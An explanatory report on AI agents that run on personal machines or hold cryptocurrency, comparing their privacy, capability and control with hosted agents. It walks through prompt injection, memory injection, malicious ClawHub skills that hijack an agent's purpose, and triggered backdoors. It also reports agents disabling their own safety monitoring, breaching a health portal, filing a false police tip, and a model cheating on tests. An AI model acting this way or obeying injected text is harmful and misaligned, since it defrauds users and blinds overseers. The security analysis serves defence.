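# AI Agents on Blockchains and Personal Machines: Effects on Safety and Control

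## Local agents, blockchain agents and the meanings of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and carry out multi-step tasks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer hosted agents, whose model and software run on the company's servers under its rules. Since about 2024, other developers have built agents that run on the user's own computer, agents that hold and spend cryptocurrency, and some that do both. Supporters say these agents give control back to the user. The OpenClaw Foundation, which maintains a widely used program for running an agent at home, promises AI that "answers to you and you alone". Critics reply that such agents are easier to attack and harder to stop, and that it is harder to find anyone responsible when one does damage.

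*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) is the main academic assessment. This survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group at Cornell Tech, Yale, the Technion, the University of Bern and other universities, concludes that crypto and AI are still in the very early stages of being meaningfully combined. One chapter covers five popular claims that the survey rates as misleading or half true. IC3's industry and foundation partners funded the work. Several authors work at blockchain companies, and one of the two editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which builds software that connects blockchains to outside data. They have little reason to play down cryptocurrency's promise, so the survey's skeptical findings probably deserve more trust than its optimistic ones. In the University of Bern's announcement of the survey,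 Juels described cryptography as a "hard" technology with rigorous guarantees and AI as a "soft" one that nobody fully understands. Much of the trouble with these agents starts where AI output controls cryptographic systems.

### What an agent consists of

A print shop owner might want an agent to read the shop's email and pay its invoices. The agent's core is a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money itself, so the surrounding software does this. When an invoice arrives, the software assembles a prompt from the owner's standing instructions, notes from memory, a list of available tools and the text of the email. The model replies with either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, for example to look up order 118. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything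 to the model again, repeating this loop until the model replies without requesting a tool.

The tools set the limits of what can go wrong. In the March 2026 version of OpenClaw, they include file operations, web requests and shell commands (typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer), according to *ASTELD* (2026). Users can also add skills, which are instructions, often with code, that teach the agent a task. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's memory consists of plain text files and a small database on the user's disk. The last part is the credentials, the passwords and keys that outside services accept as proof that the agent may act. According to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, these belong to the Gateway, the component that also manages the agent's message channels and its policies.

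The print shop's model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, with no reliable separation between them. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a line in white type at the foot of an invoice might contain a different account number and a request for payment today. In memory injection, the attacker plants a false record in the agent's stored history, perhaps a note that the paper supplier changed banks in March, and the harm comes weeks later when the agent relies on it. Hosted and local agents are vulnerable to both attacks because they feed outside text to a model.

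Hiding credentials from an agent's model only partly protects against theft. In ElizaOS, an agent framework for blockchains, only the plugins handle credentials, and *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) found that this design works as intended. An attacker therefore cannot trick the agent into revealing its key. But the plugin still uses the key when the model outputs a payment request, so an attacker who can manipulate that output can steal funds without ever seeing the key.

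### Keys, wallets and transfers that no one can undo

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under a common protocol, designed so that no single party can alter it. Allen and colleagues compare it to a public bulletin board that only grows. The notices on the board are transactions, such as "account A sends 50 coins to account B". The computers agree on the order of these transactions, which prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice. Bitcoin introduced the idea in 2008.

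Authority over an account rests on a private key, a long secret number. A wallet is the software or hardware that holds this key. To pay someone, the wallet uses the key to compute a signature on the transaction, and the computers of the network can check the signature without learning the key. They do not check who is asking, or why. (The coins never sit in the wallet. They are entries in the shared record, and the key is the power to change those entries.)

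Some blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts, which run as written when someone calls them. A smart contract could hold a customer's deposit and release it to the print shop once two of three named people have signed. Users pay a fee for the contract's calculations because every computer in the network repeats them. Heavy computation, such as running a large language model, therefore has to happen elsewhere. So an "agent on a blockchain" is nearly always an agent that runs on an ordinary computer and has a key to a blockchain account.

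*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) explains how using a blockchain differs from an agent's usual dealings with web services. If a weather service returns a wrong answer, the agent can ask again, but the blockchain network provides no way to reverse a finalised transfer. The credential for a web service usually carries limited permissions, and the service can cancel it, whereas anyone who has a private key can spend the money it controls. Language models add a further difficulty because the same input can produce different output on different runs. After a transfer is final, the recipient may still choose to send the money back, and some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze coins at a given address.

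*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent that interacts with a blockchain as a list of five items, *a* = (*id*, *keys*, *caps*, *M*, *α*): an identifier such as an account address, the keys the agent controls, the capabilities it declares, a reference to its model, and a level of autonomy that is assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. The print shop's agent would have one address, one key, the capability "pay invoices", whatever model the owner picked, and the level "semi-automatic" if the owner confirms each payment. An ordinary account enforces only the link between address and key, and the network does not verify the agent's stated capabilities, model or level of autonomy.

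### How the two kinds of agent arose

The cryptocurrency agents came first. In 2024 Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey built and gave an account on X, became famous for promoting a joke cryptocurrency. In October of that year ai16z popularised an open-source framework for such agents, along with a trading agent built on it. Ai16z was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that governs funds or software by votes tied to smart contracts. The project changed its name to ElizaOS in January 2025 to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z (*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, 2026). The framework's developers wrote in *Eliza* (2025) that they built it because no existing framework worked well with "web3", the family of applications that run on blockchains. Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based agents had a total market value of $8.6 billion in December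 2024, though this figure reflects traders' hopes and is little evidence of what the agents could do.

OpenClaw developed without any of this. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under another name in November 2025 and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It lets a person send instructions through an ordinary messaging app to an agent on a home computer. In February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI, and wrote on the site steipete that a foundation would keep the project open for people who want to own their data. The foundation is now an American non-profit, and it reports 4.5 million new "claws" every week. OpenAI is one of its major donors and employs Steinberger. This is slightly awkward for a project that offers independence from big AI companies, though OpenClaw says OpenAI has committed to keeping it independent.

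Meanwhile, blockchain developers have been drafting standards for on-chain registries, such as the ERC-8004 proposal for Ethereum, where agents can list an identity and build a reputation. Most of this work is at an early stage. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents, of which two had reached final status, although developers often deploy a standard while it is still a draft.

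### Four things that "decentralised" can mean

People call both ElizaOS agents and OpenClaw agents decentralised, but the word can mean four different things: the agent's software runs on the user's machine, the model runs there, money moves on a blockchain, or tokens spread ownership and decision-making among many people. Each of these can occur without the other three.

Local software is the part of an agent that is easiest to mistake for the whole system, though the model may run elsewhere. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) separates the environment that executes commands on the user's machine from the model provider, which can be Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a model on local hardware. If the print shop's owner chooses Claude, the software sends the text of each invoice to Anthropic every time it consults the model, and Anthropic can cut the connection.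 Anthropic restricted access in April 2026, when it stopped Claude subscriptions from powering outside tools such as OpenClaw, even though the agents ran on users' own machines. Users who wanted to continue had to pay by usage, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). In May the company let subscribers use these tools again with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

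To run the model locally as well, the owner needs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In late March, Hugging Face, a company that distributes such models, had published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) for subscribers who had been cut off. It offered two options, an open model on someone else's servers, which it called the fastest way back to a capable agent, or an open model on one's own hardware, for privacy and full control. An open model is therefore not always local. The smallest model that OpenClaw's setup recommends needs at least 8 GiB of memory, which an ordinary laptop can provide, but OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that a model that answers a short prompt may still fail at an agent's work. It also explains how to set a hosted model as a fallback, in which case the agent switches to a company's paid model when the local one returns an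 error. The agent's software can also run on a rented server and call a model on a computer at home, and many people run a local model without an agent.

An agent can make payments on a blockchain without running on its owner's machine. According to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Virtuals Protocol provides managed infrastructure for agents on a blockchain called Base, and more than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. A fully local agent, meanwhile, can pay by bank transfer. Allen and colleagues point out that agents already use conventional financial systems automatically, so a blockchain wallet is one of several ways to let software pay.

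Finally, tokens concern who makes decisions. In a typical DAO, members vote on matters such as upgrades and spending in proportion to the tokens they hold. This doesn't determine where the software runs, so a DAO can vote on an agent that runs entirely in one company's data centre. By contrast, OpenClaw's software runs on users' machines all over the world, but in OpenClaw's own words, "Peter keeps making the calls". Users may copy and alter the code under its open licence, which does check Steinberger's power, though in a different way from a vote.

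### Two versions of the invoice agent

The print shop's agent can take two forms. In the hosted version, a company runs the model and the software, the owner connects a mailbox and a business bank account, and the agent pays through the bank. In the decentralised version, the owner runs OpenClaw or similar software on the shop's computer, with an open-weight model on the same machine, and the agent pays suppliers in stablecoins from a wallet whose key it can use. This version uses no tokens other than the stablecoins. A group of shops could use a DAO to control a shared wallet, but a single owner has no need to vote.

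Control over either agent consists of four powers: to see what it does, to restrict it, to correct it and to stop it. These powers could be held by the owner, the provider, the state, or outsiders such as a supplier, a bank or someone harmed by a mistake.

| Power | Hosted version | Decentralised version |
|---|---|---|
| See | The provider can log everything; the owner sees what the provider displays; the bank sees payments; a court can demand records from either company | The owner can read all files and logs; anyone can see the transfers, but not the reasons for them |
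| Restrict | Provider's filters, owner's settings, bank's limits | Owner's settings, plus any rules built into the wallet |
| Correct | Provider can repair the software; bank can sometimes recall a payment | Owner can edit memory and settings; money returns only if the recipient or the coin's issuer cooperates |
| Stop | Owner, provider or bank, and the state through any of them | Owner, or someone with access to the machine or the key |

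The owner of the decentralised version gains most in the first row. OpenClaw's memory files open in any text editor, so an owner who wonders why the agent trusts a supplier can check them. Outsiders can follow every transfer from the wallet, which is far more than a bank would show them, but the public record does not reveal how a particular agent is configured, as *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* notes of ElizaOS. Two technologies might fill that gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, meant to shield programs and data even from the machine's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running inside. A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics alone to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A supplier could in principle use either to check which program sent a payment, but not whether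 that program had good judgement.

The owner of a local agent may have the power to restrict it without using that power. OpenClaw can hold a risky action until a person approves it, and it can confine commands to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with few privileges. According to its documentation, the sandbox is off by default and commands run without approval because the program is a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Even if the operator deserves trust, the people who send the operator email may not. A local model also lacks the safety filters that hosted providers apply, so moving to the shop's own computer removes one set of restrictions and leaves the owner to supply others.

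Decentralisation does not always transfer a power from one party to another, and correction is the clearest example. If the hosted agent pays a forged invoice, the owner can ask the bank to recall the payment, though the bank may not get the money back. If the decentralised agent pays it, the owner cannot recall the payment, and in most cases nobody else can either.

Talk of "autonomous" wallets exaggerates how hard it is to stop an agent. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, the ability to keep running despite tampering or attempts at shutdown. Current agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. A wallet automates payment but adds neither kind of autonomy, so the print shop's owner can still shut the agent down. This would change only with a self-sovereign agent, one that pays for and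 continues its own operation without a human sponsor, because it would have no owner to shut it down.

### When the user's gain is the public's loss

The features that free the owner from the provider also free the owner from everyone who acts through the provider. Blockchain developers value censorship resistance, the guarantee that a valid transaction will go through no matter who objects. This means that no bank can freeze the print shop's account over a false alarm the day before wages are due, or the account of a gang whose agent sends forged invoices to print shops. The missing safety filters also benefit both honest and criminal owners, because no company supervises the model, whether it is handling confidential mail or a list of victims. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, observes that a software agent cannot become a counterparty in conventional finance until someone has passed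 identity and money-laundering checks and settled who is liable. On a blockchain, an address controlled by software can start trading at once. Those checks take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy, but they also let a victim find out whom to sue.

The public is not necessarily safe when a company holds these powers. Anthropic used them in April to restrict subscriptions, which inconvenienced paying customers. Axios described the motives as cost, capacity and control over the use of the models. A provider can stop a dangerous agent, but it can also stop a harmless one that has become expensive, or fail to notice the dangerous one. The hosted arrangement does give the public an identifiable firm with records, staff and assets, to which a victim can complain and a court can send an order. With a decentralised agent, the burden moves to the owner. Gong holds that the legal principal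 behind an agent remains a person or an institution, however much the software does. The print shop's owner can be found at a street address, but a wallet is identified only by a string of characters, and a court order is of little use until someone connects it to a name.

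## What running an agent on your own machine gives the user

The case for running an agent locally rests on four claims: private data stays on the user's machine because the model that reads it runs there too, no provider can change or withdraw the model, the user sets the rules, and the software serves the user alone because no company is in between. All four assume that the model runs on the user's hardware along with the agent's software. Advocates tend to present the claims together, but each depends on something different. Whether a provider can withdraw the model depends only on where its files are stored, while privacy depends on how often the user still needs the internet. The claim that the software serves the user alone is the weakest, because it depends on how someone else trained the model.

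### Buterin's six threats

Vitalik Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) is one of the more candid accounts of trying to live by these premises. Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants local AI to succeed, which makes his account of its failures more believable. He fears that people are getting used to "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI". He is almost as critical of the local AI scene, much of which he considers careless about security, and he warns readers not to copy his tools assuming they are secure. His post lists six threats.

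| Threat | Effect of moving the model home | What else Buterin does |
|---|---|---|
| The operator of a remote model keeps, uses or sells private data | Removes the threat, as long as the owner never calls a remote model | Uses local models first |
| Other online services, such as search engines, collect private data | None | Keeps reference works on disk |
| Text from outside turns the model against its owner | None | Sandbox; human approval for messages to other people |
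| The model leaks private data by accident | None | The same |
| The model's maker has trained in a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off | None | Sandbox, which limits what the model can reach |
| Other software has bugs or backdoors | None | Has the AI write small programs to replace large outside ones |

Running the model on your own machine removes only the threat from the remote operator. The owner has to deal with the other five threats separately, and Buterin put a good deal of work into adding protections that his laptop didn't come with. He starts the agent inside a sandbox, where it can see only one folder and any other files he allows. He also wrote a small program that controls the agent's access to his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and write to Buterin himself, but it needs his approval to write to anyone else. When he tested this setup with a request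 to send a scam email, the model refused the first time and warned him the second. He doesn't rely on the model to catch such requests, since a cleverer attack might get past it.

### What the laptop could do

Buterin mostly used Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. He finds a model too annoying to use if it writes fewer than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Qwen3.5 35B produced 90 tokens a second on a laptop with Nvidia's 5090 graphics chip, 51 on a laptop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max Pro chip, and 60 on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop machine. He also tried the next size up, with 122 billion parameters. It did not fit in the Nvidia laptop's 24 GB of graphics memory. The other two machines have 128 GB and could hold it, but they ran it at 18 and 22 tokens a second, less than half his minimum. An owner who pays for more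 memory may therefore get a better model that is too slow to use.

He suggests that people who cannot afford such a laptop buy one computer with friends and connect to it remotely. This is sensible, though whoever keeps the machine then becomes a small provider.

The 35-billion-parameter model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km (the true figure is 2,768 km). It failed most clearly when Buterin asked for a cryptographic routine in Vyper, a language for smart contracts. He tried repeatedly to get the model to fix its mistakes, went back to writing the code by hand, then gave up and sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt. He concludes that laptop models do well at "bounded" tasks such as transcription, translation and summaries, but are not powerful enough to work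 as independent agents that keep improving a piece of code. Coding and other intellectual work are among the tasks he cares about most.

Ellis, a software founder, reported in June 2026 that a workstation graphics card running Qwen models paid for itself within two or three months at a small company (*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*). Ellis still does not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it can fall into endless loops or make things up. These faults show up most when the owner quantises the model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it fits on a consumer card.

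### The price in capability

Models have improved a lot since April. How much capability a local user gives up now depends on whether they run the best open-weight model or one that fits on a laptop. Enthusiasts often quote figures for the best open-weight models, which are far too big for a laptop.

Those models are about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in early November, and by this method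 it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the true frontier. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months from the start of 2026.

The gap is wider on cybersecurity. In Barry's October comparison for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute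 (AISI) has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model available for download since November, on simulated networks. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

Benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that they lag closed models by four to six months on benchmarks with public data and by eight to ten months on those with private data. The lags change with every release, but the difference between them is a reason to doubt the shorter estimate. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled on 11 tasks taken from Epoch's own work, even the well-defined ones, although no model of either kind reliably met Epoch's standards. However, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox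 browser and campaigns for open AI, argues in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, estimates that equipment to run the big open models, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, would cost £30,000 to £40,000. Hegghammer, an academic, had good reason to want a private model because his material includes jihadist propaganda. He spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards. The strongest model they can run at a decent speed, Qwen3.8 27B, can handle perhaps 70 per cent of the tasks he gives to agents. But he does not always know beforehand which tasks it can handle, so he hesitates to use it for anything important and urgent.

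Estimates of how many months models on home hardware lag behind the frontier are harder to find. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single top gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind, but warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Hegghammer thinks the gap grew after that, when agents arrived and weak models proved bad at using tools.

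Small models keep getting better, though. In early December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a successor to the model on Buterin's laptop. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use. It runs in 18 GB of memory, according to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. An earlier model in the same series needed roughly 30 to 40 GB, according to Raschka's *Using Local Coding Agents*. The new model scores 25 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses a different scale from the one in Raschka's comparison. On this index, it is five points ahead of the model on Hegghammer's two cards and only one point behind the much larger Mistral Large 4.

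The gap may matter less than it seems for paying invoices. Reading an amount and an account number off a page is a bounded task, but it is much harder to judge whether a supplier's note about a new bank account is genuine, and a mistake there costs more.

### Private data that leaves anyway

A weak local model also undermines privacy, because the owner will be tempted to send someone else the tasks it cannot do. Buterin did this with the Vyper routine, which presumably contained nothing personal. A dispute with a supplier does contain personal details, and an agent that can fall back on a hosted model may send those details without asking the owner.

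Data also leaves by other routes. The shop's email provider usually holds each invoice before the agent reads it, and a web search about a supplier reveals something about the shop to the search engine. Buterin keeps all of Wikipedia and a collection of technical manuals on his disk, partly to give search engines less information about himself.

He accepts that he will sometimes need a stronger remote model, and he wants to reveal less when he uses one. The local model could remove private details before passing a question on, the request could travel through a network that hides who sent it, and the remote computer could run the model inside a TEE. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that it cannot read, would offer stronger protection, but it needs so much extra computation that anyone who could afford it could also run the same model at home.

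Hegghammer has mostly given up on his own hardware. He now trusts his taxes, emails and diary to a European company that runs large open-weight models and promises to store nothing. He admits this is less secure than a machine that works with the internet unplugged. He also argues that if privacy requires expensive equipment, only the rich will have it, so society would do better with shared data centres that protect privacy, much as a solar farm is more efficient than panels on separate roofs. This seems right as an objection to everyone running agents locally, but it has less force for a shop that already owns a good enough computer and only needs the agent to read invoices.

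### A model that nobody can take away

The best-supported premise is that no provider can withdraw the model. A downloaded model is a file on the user's disk, so it will work next year as it does today, whatever happens to the company that made it.

A user can lose access to a hosted model even when its provider wants to keep offering it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In the meantime, anyone whose agent depended on one of those models had to find another. An agent running on a local model would have kept working.

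Advocates of local execution worry about this dependence, but it also gives many regulators the off switch they want, since a single order to one company removed both models for everyone. No such switch exists for a model that people have already downloaded. AISI counts private hosting among the real benefits of open-weight models, but points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards. A government that worries about open models therefore has to act before developers publish them. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban would not have stopped the copy already on the print shop's disk from running.

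### Rules without a provider

The owner of a local agent decides what it may read and which tools it has, and can swap the model without asking anyone. But a provider also does several jobs for its customers, mostly out of their sight, and with a local agent these go undone unless the owner does them.

One of these jobs is monitoring the traffic of many customers, which gives the provider a chance of noticing when someone sends the same forged invoice to a thousand print shops. Each shop sees only its own invoice. A provider can also suspend an account when its agent starts sending scam emails, perhaps before the customer realises that an attacker has taken over. When the provider discovers a flaw, it can repair the model or the software for everyone at once. Local agents get the repair only when their owners hear of the flaw and install the update, and some owners never will.

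Providers can also enforce refusals from outside the model, with separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. An open-weight model keeps whatever reluctance its developer trained into it when a user downloads it, but the download doesn't include these outer checks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested how well safeguards stop people who want help with cyberattacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The tests came from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they don't separate the effect of the models' training from that of any outer checks. Even if an agent on a user's own machine came with outer checks, the user could switch them off.

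What the print shop's owner loses is a second check on the day that a stranger's email takes control of the agent.

Providers did not always do these jobs well in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user who runs an agent locally therefore gives up monitoring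 that an agent may tamper with.

Anthropic's record is similar. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, for example, one Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a kind of central fix that only a provider can make. These incidents happened while the company was testing and using its own models, so they are weak evidence of how often customers' agents go wrong.

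Both companies found misconduct in their own systems and published it, though sometimes months late. Nobody could compile a similar record for local agents, because no company holds their logs and an owner whose agent has done something embarrassing has little reason to announce it. Fewer published incidents involving local agents would therefore be weak evidence that they behave better.

### Whom the model serves

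Buterin hopes for software that is aligned with the user "instead of being aligned with a corporation". Owning the computer doesn't achieve this, because the developer has already shaped the model. Training adjusts billions of parameters until the model responds as the developer wants, and the user downloads those parameters. The model does the same calculations wherever it runs, so if a developer trained it to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase, it would still approve those invoices on a print shop's own computer.

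Buterin calls this a backdoor, and it is hard to find. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so an owner could test it for months without noticing anything. Inspecting the parameters does not help much, since they are a long list of unlabeled numbers. The training data might reveal the backdoor, but developers rarely share enough about it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Buterin also notes that almost all "open" models are open-weight and not open-source. He reports no backdoor in the models he used.

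A sandbox without internet access would keep a backdoored model from sending files to its maker, but it would not prevent harm from the model's answers, such as a subtle flaw in code or a recommendation to pay the wrong supplier. An agent that pays invoices also needs some connection to the outside world.

Anyone who downloads a model gets its unintended tendencies along with its skills. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model also violated instructions. Hosted models have undesirable tendencies too, as the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic show, and their customers cannot examine the parameters.

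One benefit of running an agent's model on the owner's machine is that the model doesn't change unless the owner changes it, so test results from January still apply in June. Outside researchers can also study the same model and retrain it. Customers of a hosted model have to take the provider's word for what changed. But the owner of a local agent still has to trust the model's developer, who may be on another continent and, unlike a hosted provider, usually doesn't have the owner as a customer.

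## How agents on personal machines are attacked

Attackers can take over a local agent without a backdoor in its model. Most of the attacks that researchers documented in 2026 worked on ordinary models and came through a web page, an add-on or a misconfigured network port.

Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages to the outside world. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, finds all three properties in OpenClaw. The print shop's agent needs all three because it has to read the shop's accounts, open email from anybody and write to suppliers.

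Running the agent on the owner's computer makes this combination more dangerous. Unless the owner has set up a barrier, the operating system treats a command from the agent as if the owner had typed it. The agent can therefore open whatever the owner can, including tax returns and passwords saved in a browser. *How to use OpenClaw safely* (Corrons, 2026) uses the term "delegated compromise" for an attack that exploits all the permissions an owner has given an agent. Those permissions extend to websites where the owner is already signed in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through these sessions without a conventional exploit.

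Researchers have studied OpenClaw more closely than any other local agent, which partly explains why so many of its flaws are known.

### Web pages that take over the agent

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, by McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at the security company HiddenLayer, describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked OpenClaw to summarise the page. They disguised part of the text as the model's own reasoning, which made the model more likely to follow the instructions. The agent downloaded a script from the researchers' server and ran it outside any sandbox, without asking the user for approval.

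The script added a few lines to a file of standing tasks. OpenClaw copies this file into the prompt at the start of every new session and, by default, tells the model to carry out the tasks every 30 minutes. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for new instructions. The researchers used these instructions to make the agent send them the user's keys and tokens for other services, which OpenClaw stored unencrypted in a single file.

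This was one attack on the researchers' own installation, and they give no success rate. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports a broader test, in which 113 of 205 attacks (55 per cent) on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. Attempts to steal credentials succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and attempts to hide traces of the attack 36 per cent.

A web page can also attack an agent without deceiving the model. Early versions of OpenClaw accepted the address of a control server from a link and connected to it without asking, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). If the owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker received the access token and could run commands on the owner's machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that even agents that accepted connections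 only from their own computer were vulnerable, because the owner's browser runs on that computer and makes the connection. OpenClaw released a fix in late January 2026, a few days before the flaw became public, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

In August researchers found a flaw that exists only when the model runs on the owner's machine along with the agent. Nvidia's NemoClaw, a tool for deploying OpenClaw agents, left the program that serves the local model open to the network. Waqas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* that a malicious website could reach this program and alter the template that turns a conversation into input for the model. The attacker's instructions would then be included in every conversation, and neither the user nor the agent could see them. Nvidia had fixed the flaw for macOS and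 Linux but not yet for Windows, according to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026). Owners who ran the model locally for privacy were therefore exposed to an attack that those using Claude through OpenClaw did not face.

### Malicious skills

Skills reach most OpenClaw users through ClawHub, a public marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a publisher needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill there. Snyk, another security company, points out that an installed skill has all the agent's permissions.

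A malicious skill usually offers an ordinary function, such as a calculator or a news summary, with instructions to install another program first. The user or the agent installs this program, which is malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found this trick in 86 per cent of them. The malware typically looks for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. A few skills target the agent itself. One describes the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and rewrites its prompt to make spreading the skill part of the agent's purpose.

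Most of the malicious skills on ClawHub came from a few large campaigns. The security company Koi disclosed the biggest, ClawHavoc, on 1 February 2026. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. By 5 February researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* quotes a warning that roughly 15 per cent of skills contained malicious instructions. The figure appears to come from a 4 February press release by the antivirus company Gen (2026), which gives it as "nearly 15% of the skills seen". The release announces a skill scanner and a marketplace of vetted skills, but doesn't include how many skills Gen examined, how it chose them or what it counted as malicious. Corrons, who works for Gen, repeated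 the figure the next day, also without giving a method.

Other counts from the same weeks suggest that Gen's figure was plausible. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* puts the share at around 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the first week of February. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and that 335 of them belonged to one campaign. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

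Studies that describe their methods in more detail found much lower shares. Snyk described its scan in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), and *ClawdPwned* audited ClawHub separately. Two larger studies looked beyond ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered two registries that list skills for coding agents such as Claude Code.

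| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen | Not stated | Not stated | Nearly 15% | Not stated |
| Koi, as given in *ClawHub Security Signals* | 2,857 | 341 | 12% | Audit of ClawHub |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Scan, then manual check of some flagged skills |
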